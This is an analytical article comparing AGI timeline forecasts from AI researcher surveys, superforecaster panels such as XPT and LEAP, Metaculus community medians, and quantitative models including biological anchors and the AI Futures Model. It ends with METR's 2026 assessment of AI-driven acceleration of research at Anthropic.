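- Managers at the companies encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- People who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to leave universities for the companies.
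- The companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

The first reason suggests that outsiders should give more weight to the companies' staff, and the last two suggest giving them less. Social pressure on academics is harder to interpret. If it keeps them from saying what they believe, then anonymous surveys would be more trustworthy than public statements. But it could also keep them from thinking about the question, in which case even honest survey answers would be of little use.

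The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many people hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined. They found some interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample leans heavily towards people who take the subject seriously. Of 25 interviewees, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this doesn't mean that 80% of the field would agree. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the interviewees' positions into categories.

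One interviewee, a professor from China, reported that people there generally think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. This seems to conflict with the early dates that Asian respondents give for HLMI, but the two are consistent if researchers in China expect machines to match people fairly soon and don't expect the machines to improve themselves explosively afterwards.

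### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

A common objection to these surveys is that AI researchers have no particular skill at predicting the future. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, citing research showing that experts often forecast badly in their own subjects. They also point out that their respondents' dates differ so much that most of them must be wrong, and that small changes in wording move the answers by decades.

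They defend the surveys by arguing that an average can be fairly accurate even if the individual guesses are poor, and that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to guess because they know the technology and how it has progressed. They want readers to use the surveys alongside trends, economic models and the judgements of skilled forecasters.

The point about averages is true only when people make different mistakes. If some respondents are ten years too early and others ten years too late, their errors cancel out. But if a question's wording makes nearly everyone answer later, as naming the years seems to do, asking thousands more people will make the average more precise without correcting that bias. The second part of the defence is better. A large change in researchers' opinions presumably comes from something they know about, so readers have a reason not to ignore it,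 though this doesn't show that 2047 is accurate.

The survey also includes a forecast that depends less on researchers' skill at prediction. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Suppose someone has worked on machine translation for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time. At the same speed, it would need another 20 years. The median result of this calculation in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

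This somewhat supports the earlier date, since researchers should judge their own area better than the whole of human work. However, HLMI arrives only when the slowest area has caught up, and 19 years is the answer for a typical area. The calculation also ignores acceleration, which would make the date earlier. These errors work in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger.

### What the surveys are missing

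The most recent forecasts in the table are from October 2023. At that time no AI system had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and no agent could work on software for hours. Even people who answered in 2024 had seen none of the advances of 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more recent, but it includes people from policy and other fields, so its median of 2050 isn't an update to the AI researchers' estimate of 2047.

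Researchers would probably answer differently now. Most of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed named evidence that would change their minds, such as AI discovering new algorithms or writing 10,000 lines of code without an error. The PhD student who thought language models couldn't have groundbreaking ideas said so a year before AI produced a series of results in research mathematics. Few people could see those results without changing their forecast at least a little, though the student could reasonably remain unconvinced, because a proof isn't the same as a new direction for AI research.

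Researchers' views about policy seem to have changed. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions are different, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

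Researchers who want to slow AI development don't necessarily expect AGI sooner. One might want a pause because she expects AGI in two years, and another because he thinks existing systems already do too much damage. Inferring timelines from such attitudes is risky, because researchers in the 2023 survey moved their HLMI forecasts 13 years earlier while becoming less likely to expect a catastrophe.

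## How have trained forecasters' expectations changed?

AI researchers forecast earlier dates after ChatGPT came out, but most of them had little practice at forecasting. In 2022, superforecasters, who have a lot of practice, expected advanced AI about 14 years later than a group of experts did. By spring 2026, they expected AGI three years earlier than a larger panel of experts did. The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds considerably, but the 2026 experts were mostly different people and answered a different question.

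### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran for four months in 2022. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. No one can check a forecast for 2100 soon, so on distant questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called "reciprocal scoring". It also gave prizes for good written arguments. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these were the first AI timeline forecasts that superforecasters had made with such incentives.

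The forecasters last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The AGI question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and few people answered it.

| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

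The full group of experts included people who study nuclear weapons or pandemics. With only five AI specialists, one person's change of mind could have moved their median a long way. The superforecasters' and experts' probabilities of AGI by 2100 were only about ten percentage points apart, so they disagreed less about whether AGI would arrive this century than about whether it would arrive in the first half.

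A few more people answered the question about advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a list of tests. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. The 14-year gap between the medians was small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty, as the two intervals overlap by more than sixty years.

The spread (standard deviation) of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of AI specialists' dates rose by 35%. The views of superforecasters and experts didn't converge over four months of argument, and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

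People who expected early dates pointed to recent progress and to the possibility that larger models would keep getting better. They also noted that the people who had thought most about timelines tended to have shorter ones. Others thought that scaling might stop working and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. One unusual argument for a late date was that we may be living in a simulation where AGI is impossible to build.

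Many more people answered a survey held after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the 59 experts gave it 25%. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. The two extra years are unlikely to explain the difference.

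They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. These forecasts contradict each other, since any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The institute hadn't offered rewards for accuracy in the follow-up survey, and people seem to have answered it with less care. This is a reason to be wary of quoting the 13% as the superforecasters' settled view, and almost as wary of the 2060 date.

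### Superforecasters who expected AGI much sooner

Samotsvety, a group of unusually successful superforecasters who had followed AI closely, published a forecast in January 2023 that gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the first two figures puts the median forecast at about 2042.

Samotsvety used its own definition of AGI, a system that could pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has experts to consult. Its members had also seen ChatGPT, unlike the forecasters in the tournament. But the superforecasters in the follow-up survey answered in the same months as Samotsvety and still gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Their survey required AGI to be a cheap substitute for human labour or to have effects as large, a higher standard than Samotsvety's. Even so, the difference in definitions could explain the whole gap only if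 it shifted forecasts by several decades.

Forecasters with good records on geopolitical questions evidently can still disagree about AI. The forecasts don't show whether Samotsvety's members gave earlier dates because they knew more about AI, or had studied AI because they already thought it would soon be important.

### How does Metaculus combine its forecasts?

Metaculus doesn't select its forecasters. According to its *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus scores each person in a way meant to reward stating what they really believe.

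Journalists usually quote Metaculus's community prediction, which is based on the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose, to simplify, that five users expect AGI in 2030, 2031, 2035, 2040 and 2045. The ordinary median is 2035. If the users who chose 2030 and 2031 have just updated their forecasts, and each of those forecasts counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted median is 2031.

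This weighting lets the community prediction respond quickly to news, even if users who have lost interest don't update their forecasts. But the date can also move when a different set of users becomes active, even if nobody changes their mind. Metaculus has also calculated a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with better records and pushes the result towards more extreme probabilities, to correct for biases such as excessive caution.

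Scoring gives users less incentive to forecast carefully on the AGI questions than on most others. The stronger question closes in December 2199, and users who expect AGI in the 2040s would have to wait decades to find out how well they did.

### The Metaculus dates since 2020

In 2020, the median for the stronger AGI question was about 50 years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The table adds medians that other people recorded and later snapshots of the questions.

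| When | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | No snapshot | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | No snapshot | April 2033 |
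| March 2026 | No snapshot | September 2032 |
| Early December 2026 | No snapshot | April 2030 |

Most of the fall in the Metaculus dates came before ChatGPT, though people often credit ChatGPT with it. By the end of October 2022, the stronger question's median had already fallen by about 17 years, and it fell only about another eight or nine after that. Plausible causes of the earlier fall include two systems that appeared that spring: Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The medians alone aren't enough to confirm this. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey that summer had barely changed their HLMI date since 2016, so Metaculus users seem to have reacted sooner.

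The medians then began to move later. In December 2024 the weaker question's median was almost a year later than it had been in 2023, and by October 2025 it had moved back most of another year. The stronger question's median moved about three and a half years later between February and mid-October 2025. The forecast also became less certain. In February 2025 the middle half of the distribution covered about eleven and a half years, from October 2026 to April 2038, and by the end of October it covered nearly seventeen.

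In 2026 the median moved earlier again. The reference site Longterm Wiki saved copies of the Metaculus page that show a median of April 2033 in February and September 2032 in mid-March. By early December the median was back to April 2030, the same month as in February 2025. That date was about five years away in February 2025 and less than three and a half years away in December 2026, so Metaculus users had come to expect a shorter wait.

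It is hard to find out what caused the later movements. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them, but in October 2025 the factors with the most votes on Anthony's question were a Chinese war with Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. The stronger question had a more useful entry in late 2026, when users listed the AI Futures Project's November update, which forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027, as a reason to expect AGI sooner. If many users moved their dates because of that update, the Metaculus median and the AI Futures forecast are not independent evidence that AGI is near.

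### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in 2025 as a three-year project, with over 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the experts don't build AI. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while 60 were economists and 97 were think tank researchers.

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the AGI question. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The middle half of the experts' forecast covered 26 years, so the three-year difference between the groups is small by comparison.

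Superforecasters also gave earlier dates for a nearer milestone, the first model to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. Their median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The institute can't yet report how the panel's AGI dates have changed, but it has repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists answered using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, and level 10 is for something as important as the rise of humans.

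| Group | Average level expected, 2025 | Average level expected, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures compare only people who took part in both waves, so new panellists can't have caused the change. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed more than half of the gap between them. In 2025, 38% of superforecasters picked level 7 as the likeliest, more than picked any other level. Nine months later, their most common choice was level 8, picked by 43%. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of panellists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The averages rose partly because slightly more people made large moves up than down, and partly because of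 many small changes.

The published highlights of the next two waves contain no new AGI dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast matters when comparing LEAP's dates with forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, although a government could block a release without slowing the research behind it.

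The tenth wave, in June and July, was about AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts imagined that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% a year, more than double the recent rate but far below the 15% that the organisers of the 2022 tournament had used to define transformative AI. So if this panel forecasts an early date for AGI, it doesn't necessarily expect explosive economic growth soon afterwards.

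### Why did superforecasters move ahead of the experts?

The superforecasters' median fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2026, while the experts' rose from 2046 to 2050. The experts' median probably rose because the institute asked a different group of experts, not because experts saw four years of very fast AI progress and concluded that AGI was further away.

The tournament's experts included specialists in existential risk, many of whom had chosen that work because they took dangerous AI seriously. LEAP has far more economists and policy researchers, who may have later dates. The event being forecast also changed, from passing a list of tests to outperforming professionals in every desk job, which looks harder and should have made both groups' dates later. The superforecasters' date still moved 13 years earlier, which suggests that they changed their minds.

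On a rough comparison, superforecasters' probability of AGI by mid-century about doubled between 2022 and 2026. In 2022, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Their median answers in 2026 implied about a 40% chance, not conditional on AGI arriving this century, that the panel would recognise it by 2047. The equivalent figures for experts by 2050 are 45.5% and 40%. These calculations compare different events and multiply medians, so they can't support fine distinctions.

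Superforecasters also had more reason than experts to revise their forecasts. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026 by more than experts had, and a bigger miss should usually lead to a bigger correction. This gap was specific to AI, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between the tournament's superforecasters and experts on 38 near-term questions.

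Superforecasters are no longer consistently less worried about AI than experts. In LEAP's ninth wave, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts.

### How much depends on who answers?

The best evidence that a platform's users differ from invited forecasters is a comparison of Metaculus with the tournament on 31 October 2022, the day the tournament closed. The Metaculus medians that day were 2028 for its weaker question and 2040 for its stronger one. The tournament's definition of advanced AI was harder to satisfy than the weaker question and easier than the stronger one, so Metaculus users' date for it should have been between those years. The tournament's experts said 2046 and its superforecasters said 2060, which are at least 6 and 20 years later than the date implied for Metaculus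 users.

Differences in forecast dates and definitions can't easily explain those gaps. People who chose to answer AGI questions on Metaculus were probably more interested in AI, and more inclined to expect AGI soon, than people who had joined a tournament about catastrophes in general. The tournament's scoring and team discussions might also have contributed.

Organisers who send invitations can avoid some of this self-selection, but people still decide whether to accept. An engineer at a leading AI company may not have time for a monthly survey or may worry about revealing confidential work. An economist who thinks AGI is a silly idea might decline too. LEAP could lose people at both ends of the range of opinion, and no one knows which loss affects its median more.

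Superforecasters qualify differently, by making accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over months or a few years. Dramatic change is usually unlikely over such periods, so a habit of predicting against it would have made their forecasts more accurate on most questions but less accurate on AI since 2022.

Following the same people, as LEAP does, is a good way to measure changes in opinion, but it doesn't correct for bias in who was chosen. If the panel started out with too many sceptics, its forecast date will be too late in every wave, even if the changes between waves are accurate.

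### Will AI speed up its own progress?

A small 2025 study helps show what experts and superforecasters disagree about. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The experts had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and only one had a doctorate in computer science, so they were unlike the experts in either the tournament or LEAP.

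METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

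| Situation | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' probability more than doubled when they imagined AI succeeding at month-long research, while the experts' hardly changed. METR concluded that seeing such results would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Good scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would resolve much less of it, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on these tasks by 2027.

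Participants disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they imagined that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but this didn't close the gap.

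The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians mean little. But the participants' written reasons help explain the disagreement. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it would mean AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the extreme effects even if it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* later took up the same subject with the much larger LEAP panel.

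## How do quantitative models produce a date?

A modeller has to put a number on everything the date depends on, including how much AI would speed up its own progress. The experts and superforecasters in METR's 2025 study could disagree about that speed-up without doing any calculations. Two models have been especially prominent in the debate about timelines. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) started with the human brain, while the AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, starts with the abilities of existing AI systems. The group published four sets of dates in less than a year.

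### Biological anchors

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train a transformative AI. She split this into two questions: how much computation the training would take, and how much a developer could buy in each year.

No one had trained such an AI, so Cotra used biology as a guide. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a computer could probably match the brain with between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations a second, and Cotra took 10^15 as the central figure. She then considered several "anchors" for the total computation in training:

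- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. There are about 10^9 seconds in 32 years, so this comes to 10^15 × 10^9, or 10^24 operations.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations.
- Three neural network anchors assume an AI that runs on roughly as much computation as the brain and learns by the methods of 2020. They differ in how long the AI must act before it finds out whether it did well, because slow feedback makes every lesson more expensive.
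- The genome anchor assumes an AI with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65% of the weight between them, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of them was right.

For the second question, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US national output. Together, these trends would multiply the effective computation a developer could afford by about two and a half each year.

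The probability of transformative AI by year t is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(T ≤ t) = sum of [weight of anchor × P(a developer can afford that much training by year t)]

This gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

Fairly large errors in the brain estimate have a modest effect on the date. If training needs ten times more computation, the date moves about two and a half years later while spending is still rising quickly, and about four years later once spending growth slows. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, so changing the weights, which Cotra chose by her own judgement, can move the date by decades.

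### The dispute over the brain

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that we can learn almost nothing about what a computer will need from the resources a brain uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but no one would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and Yudkowsky thought the first successful algorithm would probably be one no one had thought of yet. He also pointed out that Hans Moravec had used a similar calculation to arrive at a date of 2010. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec later moved the date to 2040.

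Holden Karnofsky replied that he used the report to put rough limits on the date, not to identify a particular year. If someone finds a much better algorithm, AGI will need less computation than Cotra estimated and will arrive sooner, so the objection is no reason to be less concerned. Kokotajlo had already suggested a version that doesn't rely on estimates about the brain. He asked what engineers could build with a trillion times more computing power than they had in 2020, and thought AGI was a likely answer.

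Karnofsky's reply is a good defence of taking AGI this century seriously, but it greatly weakens the case for treating 2052 as a median, with AGI equally likely to arrive before or after it. If the calculation mainly shows how late AGI could reasonably be, 2052 is closer to a cautious limit. Most people who cited the report gave 2052, or "about 2050", as a median.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since the other capabilities needed would soon follow, and that developers might be able to train it mostly on tasks with quick feedback. She also expected useful AI products to attract more investment and speed up research. Deep learning had also kept improving as developers scaled it up, in some cases surprisingly quickly. Her main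 reasons did not include a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model that kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement and added the effect of AI automating research. With his original settings the model predicted AGI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

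### Extending the time-horizon line

By 2025 modellers could extend the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a task long enough to count as automated coding, instead of basing their forecasts on comparisons with the human brain.

Suppose that in May 2026 the best AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.1 hours, close to what METR measured for Mythos. Suppose also that an Automated Coder (AC), the AI a company would keep in preference to its human programmers, needs an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The wait is then

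months = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

Dividing 2,000 by 3.1 gives 645, and a 645-fold increase takes about 9.3 doublings. At four months each, that is 37 months, so the date is June 2029. If AC instead needs three work-years and each doubling takes five and a half months, reaching it takes 10.9 doublings, or 60 months, and the date is May 2031.

| Horizon needed for AC | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
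|---|---|---|
| One work-year | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| Three work-years | About January 2030 | May 2031 |

Tripling the requirement delays AC by only six to nine months, because it adds about one and a half doublings. The slower doubling time delays it by 14 to 16 months. In this calculation, the date is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the trend than to errors in the length of task AC requires.

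The line still extrapolates a long way, from tasks that take a morning to tasks that take a year, which are hundreds of times longer than those on which the AI reached 80%. The measurements also change. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, most models' estimates stayed within the earlier error ranges, but the trend changed slightly.

### What moves the model off the line

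The AI Futures Model extends the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time, so the projected pace of progress can change over time. AC arrives later if limits on chip production, investment or energy slow the growth of effective compute, and sooner if AI speeds up that growth by accelerating research into better algorithms.

The line can also bend upwards without help from AI researchers' tools. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so at some point the horizon has to become infinite. An ordinary exponential never becomes infinite, so the model lets each doubling be easier than the last, which makes growth faster than exponential.

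Even a small effect of this kind can change the date. In the example with a four-month doubling time, suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one work-year after 25 months, in June 2028, a year earlier than with a constant doubling time. All the doublings together take no more than 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite by September 2029. Under this assumption, whether AC needs a horizon of one work-year or a hundred has little effect on the date.

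The date depends heavily on when growth in the horizon begins to speed up, but the reason given for expecting the horizon to become infinite doesn't show when that should happen. When one user of the December 2025 version made every doubling equally hard and left the other settings alone, AC didn't arrive in the model until 2042.

For progress after AC, the model uses another quantity, research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. An AI company with an AC can write code for experiments very quickly, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on, so choosing better experiments becomes more valuable. In the model, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives once AI's taste matches the best human researcher's.

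An intelligence explosion depends on two opposing trends. AI's taste improves, so it learns more from each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. In the December version, some simulations went from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration did not last.

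Only some of the inputs come from data. The authors call the rest intuitive guesses, and vary them from run to run.

### Three sets of dates by August 2026

The December 2025 model gave later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*, whose title year was its authors' modal year. With inputs at their medians, the old model put a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC but somewhat harder, in 2027 or 2028, while the new one put it in 2032. The authors attributed most of the change to better modelling, especially of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. They now expected a smaller speed-up, and this mattered more than any new evidence about AI.

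In April 2026 the dates moved earlier, this time mostly because of new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's revised measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also cut the horizon he thought AC needed from three work-years to one. The worked example uses these same old and new values, which move its date by two years. His actual median moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028.

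By August, Lifland and colleagues had become less confident in the time horizon and added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive. Their preferred method used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when AC arrived. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

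This method's weak point is its starting value. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4, but a METR study of programmers had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. If the staff were right, and uplift minus 1 was doubling every three and a half months, AC would arrive around the beginning of 2027. Starting from 1.2 and keeping Kokotajlo's other settings would give a date about a year later than his.

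The other new method used revenue. The authors estimated how quickly the leading AI company's revenue had risen as its models improved, guessed how much it would be earning when it had an AC, and calculated how capable its models would have to be by then. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is less impressive because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but conceded that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing.

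| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the time horizon; newer models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |

Lifland's 90% date in August was October 2070, compared with April 2030 for Kokotajlo. They used the same model, so most of this 40-year difference comes from their inputs and how far each trusted the result.

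### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The model had made this estimate look very unlikely. For the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff.

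The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
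| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would make Anthropic's progress less remarkable.

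METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Progress can speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

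*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI still could not do highly significant work alone on the most important parts of training, but that researchers had seen early signs that this might change. It also reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall factor was already above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models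 was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The December model had moved the forecast for AC several years later partly because it predicted less help from AI at this stage, and METR's estimate suggested that this prediction was wrong.

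Five days after METR's report came out, all the authors forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks, would arrive before 2028. The authors also called for a pause. They had several methods for dating SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
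| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the help that each extra ECI point provides | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods mostly agree, but several of them use Anthropic data from roughly the same year. If that year was unusual, the dates from those methods would all be too early. The straight-line method is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that AI won't speed up research any further.

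The last method is harder to trust. It discards every simulation that failed to predict the speed-up, which in Kokotajlo's version was more than 96% of them. The remaining runs are useful if the model was basically right and only had some inputs wrong, but if it left out something important, they may have matched November's figure for the wrong reasons. The authors couldn't reach firm conclusions about why their model had failed. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date for SAR moved later.

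Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling progress is such a large effect. Cotra now works at METR but wasn't involved in the report. Developers get better AI from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double.

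Researchers also need chips for experiments, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up algorithmic progress by the same amount. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to speed up ninefold for algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra allowed for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which requires a four- to ninefold speedup in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guessed that researchers needed to be about ten times as productive to keep up the pace.

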